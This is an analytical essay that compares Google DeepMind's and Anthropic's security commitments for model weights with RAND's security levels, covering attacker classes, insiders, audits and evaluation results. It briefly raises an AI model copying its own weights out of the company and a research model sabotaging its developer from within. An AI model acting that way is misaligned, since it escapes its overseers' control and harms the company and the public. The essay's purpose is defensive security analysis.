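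Google's argument holds only if a terrorist cell is very unlikely to get the weights from criminals who stole them, a possibility Google does not discuss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cell has a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights itself, a criminal group has a 20 percent chance, and a quarter of successful criminal thefts end with the cell getting a copy. The cell then has a 5 percent chance of getting the weights through the criminals (0.20 × 0.25), five times its chance of stealing them directly.

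The route might be unlikely because a stolen model is worth more to a thief who keeps it secret, and a government that steals one to help its own AI industry has little reason to arm terrorists. Whoever receives the weights also needs suitable computers and some technical skill to run the model. Still, the leaks that RAND cited show that weights can become public. A better test would be to identify the most capable thief with any reason to take the weights and estimate how likely that thief is to lose control of them or share them.

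OC3 also includes insiders, which is another problem for the third step. An employee with extremist views could be both the low-resourced person Google describes and an OC3 threat. SL2, which Google recommended for this threshold until April 2026, offers little protection against such a person.

The change to 2+ addresses much of this. In its change log, Google says the purpose is to protect against insiders and non-state actors, which covers most of what RAND puts in OC3. But Google barely changed its reasoning. It still argues that the people who would misuse the model are unlikely to be OC3-level thieves, which does not explain why the level needed to go up. The higher level makes more sense if Google now worries about insiders, or about thieves who would not be the ones using the model, but the text beside the threshold mentions neither.

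The threshold had already widened from help for a "low-resourced" actor in version 2.0 to help for "low to medium resourced" actors in version 3.0, which does not define "medium". Some people in the wider group could presumably attempt a more serious theft, yet the recommended level stayed at SL2 for another seven months. Version 1.0 also had a separate threshold for models that help experts with at least a doctorate develop new biological threats. Later versions have no such threshold, although a well-funded group with such experts would probably be better at stealing weights than an amateur.

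### The thresholds for AI research

A model reaches the highest threshold when it can do the work of any Google research team that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Here Google's reasoning leads to SL4:

1. A thief with enough computing power could use the model to develop much more capable models in a short time.
2. Those models could go far beyond the abilities covered by the other thresholds, so this one theft could bring on all the other dangers.
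3. There may be no effective defence against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman AI in the hands of such a thief.
4. Exceptional security is therefore justified even if it slows research down substantially.

The argument is stronger here than for weapons. Large companies and leading states have the most computing power, and leading states are also the most capable of stealing weights. So the actor that steals the weights may well be the one that misuses them. Google does not state this reasoning, but it fits SL4, the first level aimed at states.

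However, the same reasoning seems to call for more than SL4. If a government learned that a foreign company had automated AI research, it would have good reason to make the weights one of its top intelligence targets. Only SL5 is meant to withstand an operation of that priority. Google does not explain why it stops at SL4. One possible reason is that RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, so recommending it might have meant recommending that nobody build such a model. Later versions of Google's framework have no replacement for its own tier 4, which Google compared with SL5 in 2024.

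A model might also copy itself out of the company, which Google says its security measures help to prevent. Version 3.0 of its framework added "AI systems" to the actors who might exploit automated research. RAND's attacker classes describe people with budgets and equipment, but a model that does the work of whole research teams would probably need broad access to code and computers, much as a trusted insider has. Google acknowledges that RAND's framework was not specifically designed for the risks in this part of its own framework, but calls it the most useful reference available.

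Google recommends SL3 for its accelerated AI research threshold. Since version 3.0 of its framework, it has argued that the acceleration will come from models working together with a company's tools and procedures, so the weights alone are less useful to a thief. This is partly sound, since a thief who copied only the weights would not get Google's data centres, internal software or experienced staff. But a rival state or company might already have its own equivalents of most of these, and SL3 is not meant to stop states.

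The timing may be a bigger weakness. If a model crosses this threshold only after it has sped up research, its weights may be less protected for months while the speed-up is under way. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this by setting alert thresholds below each CCL, and it may use evidence about its own rate of progress to judge how close it is to the CCL. The warning would have to come early, because Google DeepMind said in 2025 that building the necessary security would take time.

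### Conditions and exceptions

Google describes each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". Its own obligation is weaker. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL can go ahead on security grounds if any one of these conditions holds:

- The weights have the recommended level of protection.
- Google judges the existing security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities or risks.
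- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

These conditions apply to further development as well as release, so weak security could in principle delay a model that Google only uses internally. But the second condition is very broad. Suppose three companies each have a model that can automate AI research, and all three protect it at SL2. Each could point to the other two and conclude that its own security was adequate, so none would need to reach SL4.

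Google argues in its defence that security is a collective-action problem, because the public gains little from one company protecting its model well if another loses an equally capable one. This is partly true. If three companies have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 66 percent.

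| Companies that cut their own risk from 30 to 5 percent | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One | 53% |
| All three | 14% |

In this example, most of the benefit requires everyone to act, as Google says, but one company acting alone still reduces the risk by 12 or 13 percentage points. Google's point therefore hardly justifies waiting for the others. Acting alone would help less if thieves moved on to the weakest company. The first company to reach SL4 would also show its competitors and regulators that it could be done.

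Google has changed the wording of these conditions over time. Version 2.0 warned that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped that warning but added the exception for security that matches that of other companies' models.

Google loosened its allowance for models that are no more capable than public ones. In version 2.0, it could lower a recommended level if similar models were widely available and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it can do so if similar public models have weaker security. The newer rule makes sense when anyone can download an equally capable model, but it makes less sense when customers can use that model and its weights have not leaked.

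Later versions of the framework also say less about pausing. In version 1.0, Google said that it would halt development or deployment, or take other steps, if its protections were not ready in time. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a pause. They instead set out when Google will consider the risk acceptable, which implies that a model that does not meet those conditions should not proceed.

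Google decides whether the test is met, and no outside body has to agree that its security is adequate. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review and approve Google's response when a model reached an alert threshold, while Version 3.1 refers to "the appropriate governance function". Google "aims" to inform the relevant government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

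### Are the levels too low?

SL2 can be criticized as a low bar for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Most of RAND's urgent priorities for 2024 came from SL3. Nine months after RAND set them, Google recommended SL2 for every misuse threshold outside AI research, including thresholds its models had not yet reached. Google was therefore recommending less protection for more dangerous future models than RAND had urged for existing ones.

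Google's best defense is that the levels are minimums and that its actual security may often exceed them. As a large cloud company that has protected valuable data for decades, Google probably already does much of what RAND lists for SL3. This defense is weaker if the framework is read as a recommendation to the industry, because a smaller developer could follow it fully and stop at SL2.

The argument that stricter security slows research deserves more weight, because RAND's SL3 measures restrict researchers so much. If the harm from a theft is uncertain and a developer can respond in other ways, slowing research, including safety research, is a real loss. Google makes this argument for cyberattacks and manipulation but not for weapons, where the possible harm is large and defences are hard to build. For weapons, the case for SL2 therefore depended almost entirely on who was likely to steal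 the model.

Google has answered part of the criticism by moving to 2+. The new level covers the most likely non-state attackers, provided a developer carries out the extra measures well. It still doesn't cover theft by states, and a state that stole a model for commercial reasons could later lose control of it. For weapons-related capabilities, SL3 would be easier to justify as a common minimum, because RAND defined it by the same insiders and criminal groups that Google now says it wants to stop.

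### What the model reports show

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) found that the model had not reached any CCL, though it had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had earlier.

| Domain | Main evidence | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Question sets, expert attempts to get dangerous help, and outside testing | Mostly accurate, but with too little new or detailed information to add severe harm | Not reached |
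| Cyberattacks | 12 hard tasks on individual skills; 13 simulated attacks from start to finish | Solved 11 of the 12 tasks and none of the 13 full attacks | Reached |
| Manipulation | 610 people, who either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards | More effective than the flashcards on most measures; no significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| AI research | Five research engineering tasks, with 32 hours in total for each | Better than Gemini 2.5 models on some tasks | Well below |

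The model solved 11 of the 12 individual cyber tasks, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Google's experts concluded that the model was still below the cyber CCL based on the harder tests, 13 full attacks in which it had to complete several stages in a row.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came closest to triggering a recommended security level. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the weapons CCL, for which Version 2.0 recommended SL2. Google's policy in such cases is to apply protections as if the model might have reached the threshold. After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached it. Google describes the case in the Gemini 3 Pro report but does not mention what security level it applied to the weights in the meantime.

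Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold for weapons, although it was newer and scored significantly higher on one set of biology questions. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it did not differ significantly from earlier models. Google attributes the changed result to version 3.0 of the framework, which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. The new version may be an improvement, since answering biology questions is very different from making a weapon. But it also means that a change in method can remove the need for stronger security without any change in the model.

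Google says it continues to apply "mitigations" as a precaution for both weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not give a security level for the model weights in either discussion. "Mitigations" can mean product protections, such as filters, or security against theft, so a reader cannot tell how much of the precaution concerns the weights.

The results from 2025 are a poor guide to Google's current models. In October 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Gemini 4 Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity, the area in which Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold.

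Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, reports no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. On that finding, Google has not yet reached the point at which it recommends SL3. The report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has sections on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of AI systems and access for trusted users, but no section heading mentions protecting the weights from theft.

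None of the four versions of the framework states which RAND level Google's own systems meet. Google says it tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks and other assessments and improves it in response, but the framework includes no results.

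## Adopting RAND's goals without its recommended measures

Each RAND level has a goal, which names the attackers a company should stop, and a benchmark, which lists protections that would probably stop them. A developer can adopt the goal without the benchmark. Google does this in version 3.1 of its framework, explaining in a footnote that its security levels refer to RAND's "security goals and principles" rather than its benchmarks. When Google recommends SL3 for some future model, it is asking developers to stop organised criminals and insiders, but letting each developer decide how.

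In the same footnote, Google quotes RAND's caution that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without overriding them. The quotation is accurate, but RAND also describes the benchmark measures as the estimated minimum for a system that meets the goal, and suggests that companies use them to check whether their security consistently falls short of what experts expect. Google's footnote would allow a company to replace a measure with an equally good one, as RAND intended, but it would also allow a company to never compare itself with the list, which RAND did not intend.

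General security frameworks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, had moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND worried that if AI companies did the same, they would reach "wildly different conceptions" of robust security, so it chose a more prescriptive design and attached lists of recommended measures to its levels.

Google does not specify which parts of RAND's report count as "principles". The most likely candidates are the short conclusions that follow each benchmark. For SL3, RAND advises companies to aggressively cut the number of ways to reach the weights and to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. This advice is more specific than the goal, but it still doesn't include anything an outsider could count.

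### How the distinction entered Google's framework

In version 1.0, by contrast, Google defined its own tiers by their measures and gave RAND's levels only as approximate equivalents. The first tier above ordinary practice included documenting each model's origin to SLSA Build Level 3, part of a public scheme for proving where software came from. The top tier called for separate groups of machines for training and running high-value models. These measures were specific enough that an outsider could have asked whether Google had taken them. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* found it disappointing that the measures mostly concerned developers' access to the weights, but welcomed the stated match with RAND's levels.

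Google first separated the goals from the benchmarks in version 2.0, in February 2025, when it also dropped its list of measures. It made the distinction in the main text, using the word "principles", and quoted RAND's caution in a footnote. In version 3.0, Google moved the distinction into a footnote and changed the wording to "goals and principles". Version 3.1, published 14 months after version 2.0, has the same footnote but brings back some measures as examples for three levels. Since version 2.0, Google has said it expects the measures behind each level to "evolve substantially", because AI security is still an active area of research.

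### Security Level 2+ beside RAND's lists

Google gives its fullest set of examples for Security Level 2+, the level it recommends for its misuse thresholds. The table compares these examples with RAND's lists. Red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to test defences, and a sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer system where hostile code can do little damage.

| Google's example for 2+ | RAND's SL2 | RAND's SL3 | How 2+ compares with SL3 |
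|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated insider risk teams | None; SL2 does not cover insiders | Insider threat programme guided by two US government documents | Present but vaguer |
| Background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access | None | Background checks on all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access | Present but narrower, with no repeat screening |
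| Advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers | Review and test attack by an accredited outside firm | Well-funded elite outside team with the code and employee credentials | Vaguer; no mention of outsiders, code or credentials |
| Proactive threat hunting | Search for weaknesses in the company's own systems | Frequent checks for break-ins, automatic alerts and decoys | Present but vaguer |
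| Incident response at all hours | Qualified team always on call | As SL2, with a larger security team | Present, but SL2 already has it |
| Sandboxes for untrusted inputs | No direct equivalent | A separate component that detects and blocks hostile inputs | Different measure for a related problem |
| Review of training data for tampering | Outside RAND's scope | Outside RAND's scope | Google's own addition |

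Many SL3 measures have no equivalent among the 2+ examples. Google mentions some of them elsewhere in version 3.1, usually in more general terms.

| RAND's measure at SL3 | In the 2+ examples | Elsewhere in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, even for authorised staff | Absent | Vaguer: Google calls hardened interfaces important for models at any misuse threshold |
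| At least two people approve changes to sensitive code | Absent | Vaguer: Google's SL3 may include steps against "unilateral access" |
| Limits on outgoing data, as one option | Absent | Vaguer: Google's SL3 may include steps to "prevent data exfiltration" |
| Two independent security layers | Absent | Vaguer: Google describes its general approach as defence in depth |
| Numerical caps on how many people have each kind of access | Absent | Absent |
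| Frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices | Absent | Absent |
| Critical security updates within two or seven days | Absent | Absent |
| Suppliers with sensitive access match the company's own security | Absent | Absent |

Google may have defences that are missing from these tables, because it introduces its list with "may include, for example". Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google names background checks among its existing "baseline controls", so at least one of the additional measures at 2+ was not new to the company.

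The examples are less useful to a smaller developer that wants to follow Google's recommendation. Google calls SL2 the baseline for 2+, but it adopts only RAND's goals, not RAND's list of recommended measures for SL2. The developer would have seven examples to add to a baseline it had to define itself.

### Where 2+ ends and SL3 begins

Google designed the extra measures at 2+ to protect against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against disgruntled employees, leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. These are largely the same attackers, yet Google treats 2+ as a lower level than SL3.

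Part of the difference is how much protection RAND and Google claim for their levels. RAND says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" these attackers, whereas Google says only that the extra measures at 2+ are "designed to address risks from" them, which could be true even if most of the risk remained.

The remaining difference is in the measures. Google says its SL3 may consist of 2+ and further steps to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Google says its levels stand for goals, but it uses protections to tell these two levels apart because their goals are too similar to distinguish them on their own.

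The steps that Google holds back until SL3 matter a great deal against insiders. To counter this threat, RAND considers it critical to reduce the number of people with access and to give the rest interfaces that make copying hard. A background check may catch an applicant with a criminal record, and an insider risk team may notice a researcher who starts behaving strangely, but neither stops a trusted researcher with a clean record who can read the whole file and decides to copy it. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of stealing data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, which suggests that in most cases nobody had.

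Security Level 2+ is best understood as SL2 with much of SL3's staff vetting and detection, but few of SL3's restrictions on handling model weights. It is a real improvement on SL2. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this improvement especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies.

### The case for leaving the list out

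Companies build their systems differently, so some of RAND's measures do not suit all of them. At SL3, for example, RAND recommends that a company that keeps its weights with a cloud provider use a special network for sensitive data, such as the one Amazon runs for government customers. This has little relevance to Google, which is a cloud provider itself. RAND also advises small and medium-sized companies to rely on standard security products, but thinks the best-resourced companies will gain more from adding their own.

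Lists of measures also go out of date. RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction and the AI-specific measures to change rapidly. Its limits on outgoing data, for example, work because the weights of leading models are such large files. RAND warns that this approach might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. A developer that had written the limit into its framework would then be enforcing a rule that no longer protected the weights. A goal is less likely to go out of date, because a company that promises to stop criminal groups has to improve its defences whenever those groups get better tools.

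RAND's experts did not fully agree on the SL3 list either. Some wanted it slightly stricter and others slightly looser. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Many thought that decoys, which are on the list, do not work. A company that followed the list exactly would therefore adopt measures that some of the experts would have left out. This argument is much weaker for SL2, because the experts largely agreed on its benchmark. Google recommended SL2 for every misuse threshold outside AI research from February 2025 until April 2026.

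The last argument is that security measures should be kept secret, and RAND itself recommends at SL4 that companies treat important details of their weight security as sensitive. But a company can disclose the kinds of protection it uses without disclosing the details. An attacker learns little from hearing that two people must approve changes to sensitive code, since RAND has already published that advice and any competent attacker would expect it. Disclosing that a protection is missing would help an attacker more. That is a good reason to keep the gaps from the public, but it doesn't justify hiding them from an auditor.

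### Why a goal alone is hard to check

Suppose Company A and Company B both announce that they meet SL3. Company A lets 20 people copy the weights and makes everyone else work through restricted interfaces. Company B lets 400 researchers read the full weights, but screens them twice a year and monitors what they do. Both security chiefs may sincerely believe their company can stop most insiders. RAND's experts would probably doubt Company B's claim, but outsiders who had only the announcements couldn't tell the two companies apart.

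Developers also differ over which attackers their security standards cover. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the security standard for ASL-3, its own third tier. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 has no such exception. A reader could easily take ASL-3 and SL3 to mean the same thing, although Anthropic does not call its standard SL3.

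*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found similar variety in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The three companies draw on several standards, including RAND's report, and differ in the specific controls they plan to use. Mitch and colleagues, who also work at RAND, add that competition can lead companies to see security as a costly delay. A goal without specified measures makes that pressure harder to resist, because a company can choose the least demanding interpretation and still claim to meet the goal.

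Outsiders would find it hard to judge a company's security by its results rather than its measures, because a company with no known theft may not have discovered one. According to RAND, most of the groups that run long, sophisticated intrusions go undetected for years.

Staged attacks would give better evidence, but proving a level this way would take many of them. RAND does not put a number on "likely", but suppose it means that a single OC3 operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, the cutoff RAND uses to decide whether an attack is feasible. Fourteen independent operations would all have to fail before an outsider could be 95 percent confident of this (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). Since one OC3 operation can occupy ten professionals for months and cost $1 million, the full test could cost $14 million. The company would presumably also fix weaknesses between attempts, so later attempts would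 test a different system. Any affordable check therefore also has to involve examining the protections and judging whether experts would expect them to be enough, which is the judgement RAND wrote the benchmarks to help with.

### What would make a claimed level checkable

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four elements such a scheme needs: an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. A developer that adopts a goal from RAND has at most one of these elements, the security requirements.

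They do not object to goals as such. Their proposal for government-enforced standards combines prescribed measures with required outcomes, but it also includes audits, inspections in person and test attacks by the government. A developer that wanted others to believe its claim could do some of this without waiting for a law:

- **Outside red-teaming.** The developer hires an independent team and publishes the terms of the test, including the class of attacker, the budget, the time allowed and the access given. For SL3, the team would need employee credentials, or it would test only half of the goal. One successful theft would be strong evidence against the claim, while one failed attempt would support it only a little.
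- **A confidential audit.** Independent experts inspect the real controls under a duty of secrecy and publish only their conclusion. The auditors could see the gaps that a company should not advertise.
- **A published control mapping.** For each measure in RAND's benchmark, the developer states whether it has adopted the measure, replaced it or declined it, and why. It could give the most sensitive answers to the auditor alone.

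The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine whether the developer's own assessment was sound, from robustness assessments, which test the developer's claim by other methods. An audit of a control mapping would mostly be confirmatory. Red-teaming would be a robustness assessment, and it could expose a weakness that both the developer and the auditor had missed.

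A control mapping would also suit Google's position, because it would not make RAND's list binding. A developer could decline any measure and give a reason, and the mapping would show only that the developer had considered the list.

Outsiders can already check some of SL3's measures. RAND's list includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors handling sensitive government information. RAND also looked ahead to the top level of CMMC, a US defence certification scheme, which requires a formal assessment. It took the security measures from that scheme but said it did not mean to imply any compliance process. A developer could still have an assessor check those measures, leaving only the AI-specific ones for a new kind of audit.

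### What developers had offered by December 2026

No developer appears to have published independent confirmation that it meets a named RAND level. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of research on outside audits, reports that there is no reliable way to independently verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims.

Google gives outsiders little to check. It does not say who carries out the test attacks on its infrastructure or which security level the results support. Version 3.1 of its framework provides for outside experts "as needed" when Google assesses a model's risks. As *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out, Google does not explain when it would involve them, in what role or with what information.

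Anthropic has gone further. Under its policy, it publishes Risk Reports online with some redactions, and aims to have credible independent parties review them. One report has an appendix on the security of Anthropic's model weights, with a section on "notable security controls". This is a step towards a control mapping, but the section lists only selected controls, so a reader cannot conclude anything from a control's absence.

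Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also demand an outside audit of these reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust had not asked for one. An audit would answer the question about RAND's levels only if the auditors had access to the security systems and compared them with a specific level.

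Anthropic has accepted another kind of outside certification. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate shows that an AI company can let outsiders examine its internal processes and publish the result. But it covers the management system, and a company with well-run procedures can still be unable to stop a skilled criminal group.

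METR's *Safety & Security Framework*, a non-binding template for developers, calls for both protections that meet "at least RAND SL3 security goals" and independent verification of high-stakes decisions.

Press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 came closest to an outside assessment of whether a developer met a RAND level. Anthropic says RAND had no access to its internal systems. If so, RAND lacked the evidence an auditor would need to confirm or reject a claim of SL3.

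## How Anthropic's security standards compare with RAND's levels

Anthropic built its own security tiers with advice from RAND's authors before RAND published its scale. Anthropic's third tier, ASL-3, targets roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's SL3. Since May 2025, though, ASL-3 has excluded threats from employees who can access the systems that process the weights, which SL3 covers. In 2026 Anthropic stopped planning higher tiers of its own and began citing RAND's SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, but it does not promise to follow that recommendation alone.

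### Consultation before publication

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight months before RAND published its final report. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 applied to the models Anthropic had at the time, and ASL-3 to future models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Each level combined rules for releasing a model with rules for storing it, and only the storage rules have a counterpart in RAND's scale.

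Anthropic (2023) said in its main text that it had developed its ASL-3 security measures in consultation with the people writing a forthcoming RAND report. In an appendix, it named two of them, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and said it had based its summaries of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures on their report.

Many of the ASL-3 measures from 2023 have a close relative in the SL3 benchmark that RAND published the following May.

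| Anthropic's ASL-3 in 2023 | RAND's SL3 in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Staff use the weights through managed interfaces and cannot download them directly | Interfaces that make copying hard, even for authorised staff |
| Central, restricted storage for sensitive weights | Weights in a few centrally managed places |
| Controls that require several people to act together | At least two people approve changes to sensitive code |
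| Sweeps of the premises for intruders | Frequent sweeps for intruders |
| Honeypots, which are fake targets that reveal an attacker | Decoys |
| A dedicated team of testers with ongoing access to design and code | An elite outside team with the code and employee credentials |

Anthropic's list includes none of RAND's numerical limits, such as deadlines for security updates or caps on how many people have access. Anthropic's security chief was among the experts who advised RAND, so some of the influence may also have run from Anthropic to RAND.

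### The fuller lists that Anthropic promised

Anthropic called its 2023 summaries a preview. It promised to follow the publication of RAND's report with "a more comprehensive list" of the measures it had implemented for each of the two levels.

Anthropic appears to have let the promise lapse for ASL-2. A year after RAND's report, version 2.2 of the policy still described ASL-2 security under six headings that repeat the 2023 text almost word for word. The main difference is that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to watch for distillation, saying that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter.

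Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise for ASL-3. In October 2024 it published 17 paragraphs on planned security controls, which were more detailed than the eight points from 2023. But it called them non-binding descriptions of future plans, while the promise had concerned measures already in use. It said that many of the controls were in place, but not which ones. Its later Risk Reports describe only some of its current controls.

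Anthropic has given reasons for publishing less, though not in response to this complaint. In October 2024, it said it had to balance transparency against protecting sensitive details. That month it also replaced the policy's detailed lists of safeguards with general standards, so that it could adapt as its understanding improved. These are good reasons not to make a list binding, but they don't explain why Anthropic could not publish a non-sensitive list of its ASL-2 safeguards, as it had said it would.

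Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy that October and listed four ways it had fallen short. All four concerned tests of its models, including one round that finished three days late. The missing ASL-2 list was not among them, although RAND's report had been out for more than four months. Because the promise had no firm deadline, Anthropic may not have considered the list overdue.

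Without a list of ASL-2 controls, outsiders can compare ASL-2 with RAND's SL2 only by the attackers each standard covers. Anthropic had worked with the RAND report's authors, and a list written after the final report would have let outsiders compare the two standards measure by measure. Anthropic may have had the controls in place without listing them.

### Which attackers each standard covers

Anthropic has not published a conversion between its tiers and RAND's. The table below gives an inferred one, based on the attackers that Anthropic's tiers include and exclude. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share a column because Anthropic's changelog records no change to the security standards between them. Their entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). The version 1.0 column follows Anthropic's 2023 policy, the last column follows version 2.2, and the ASL-2 column draws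 on both.

| RAND's class | ASL-2 | ASL-3 in version 1.0 | ASL-3 in versions 2.0 and 2.1 | ASL-3 in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OC2: professional opportunists | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OC3: criminal syndicates | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OC3: insiders | Some measures, but not part of the goal | Several measures, but the goal mentions only outside groups | Covered, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Only employees without access to systems that process weights |
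| OC4: standard state operations | Not covered | Partly: theft should cost states "significant expense" | Not covered if aimed at Anthropic | Not covered if aimed at Anthropic |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | Not covered | As for OC4 | Not covered | Not covered |

ASL-2 is close to SL2. By 2025 Anthropic was describing it in terms similar to RAND's, as security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". RAND's wording is "professional opportunistic efforts", which is more exact about the attacker's skill. ASL-2 goes further than SL2 in one respect, since it includes an insider risk programme that ties access to job roles, which RAND's benchmark doesn't include until SL3.

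From version 2.0 on, ASL-3 also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. SL3 covers these too, because RAND classifies operations rather than the groups behind them, and so counts an untargeted campaign by a state agency as OC2 or OC3.

Anthropic excludes about ten non-state groups from the attackers its standard is meant to stop. These groups have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Those capabilities put them above RAND's OC3 attacker category, so SL3 isn't meant to stop them either.

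ASL-3 had a stronger goal than SL3 only in version 1.0, which aimed to prevent even states from stealing the weights without significant expense. Anthropic did not say what counted as significant. An OC4 operation can spend up to $10 million, so Anthropic might have met the standard even if a government could steal the weights for $5 million. The clause was gone by version 2.1, which puts state programmes that specifically target Anthropic out of scope.

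ASL-3 protects more than SL3 does. The 2023 version covered code as well as weights, and limited who could see the company's training techniques and training settings. RAND's levels cover only the weights. Anthropic also expected ASL-3 to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees, while RAND's minimum for SL3 is 24 people or 5 percent. However, Anthropic's figure includes "security-adjacent" work, so it may include people RAND would not count.

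### A criminal syndicate

Every version of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers attacks at RAND's OC3 level. A typical OC3 operation would be ten experienced hackers with six months and $1 million trying to steal a model's weights and sell them.

The hackers might start by tricking an employee into entering a password on a fake login page. Under Anthropic's October 2024 plans, the password alone would not get them to the weights, because access also requires a physical security device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. They might instead hide malicious code in a software package that Anthropic's engineers use. The plans include scanning incoming packages and allowing only approved programs to run on employees' machines. If the hackers got in anyway, they might search for the weights and open one of the fake files that Anthropic plans to leave as bait.

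RAND recommends similar protections at SL3. The two goals are about equally strong, since Anthropic wants to be "highly protected" against such groups and RAND wants a system that "can likely thwart" them. ASL-3 is less precise about the measures. Anthropic's plans don't set a deadline for urgent updates or specify the number of independent layers, so two companies could follow them and have quite different security.

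The syndicate could also bribe an engineer who has access to the weights, and version 2.2 leaves a gap in this case. Anthropic counts the syndicate as in scope but such engineers as out of scope, and it makes no exception for those who take bribes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong technical defences leave the syndicate a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights by hacking, while weaker defences against insiders leave it a 30 percent chance of stealing them through bribery. If the syndicate tries both and the attempts are independent, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). A company at SL3 has to count both routes, even though leaving out bribery would lower its estimate of the risk to 10 percent.

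### An employee with access to the weights

RAND's OC3 category includes an engineer who maintains the servers that run a company's best model and, without being bribed or threatened, decides to copy the weights because he is angry with his employer. SL3 security therefore has to stop him.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered more insiders. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That was consistent with SL3, which is meant to stop attackers up to OC3, because RAND considers it feasible only for attackers at OC4 or above to get an agent hired.

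Version 2.2 excludes him. Anthropic now distinguishes two kinds of insider by their access:

- **Basic insiders** have neither lasting nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 covers them.
- **Sophisticated insiders** have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3 does not cover them.

The term "sophisticated" is misleading because it depends on an insider's access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated and a highly skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as basic. The insiders Anthropic excludes from the threats ASL-3 covers are those best placed to steal the weights, so ASL-3 clearly falls short of SL3 on this point.

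Anthropic treats theft of a model's weights as a secondary concern for both of the dangers that call for ASL-3. The first danger is that a model could help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that this risk comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argues that employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The second danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic mainly fears that such a model will sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

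One thief can do more harm than the first argument implies. Even if the engineer never builds a weapon himself, he could publish the weights or sell them to someone who publishes them. Large numbers of people would then have a model without safeguards, which is the outcome that worries Anthropic. The developer also can't recall leaked weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. Theft by insiders isn't necessarily negligible, even if Anthropic is right that jailbreaks are the more likely route.

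The second argument is sounder, but it raises the question of why Anthropic requires a standard against theft at that threshold at all.

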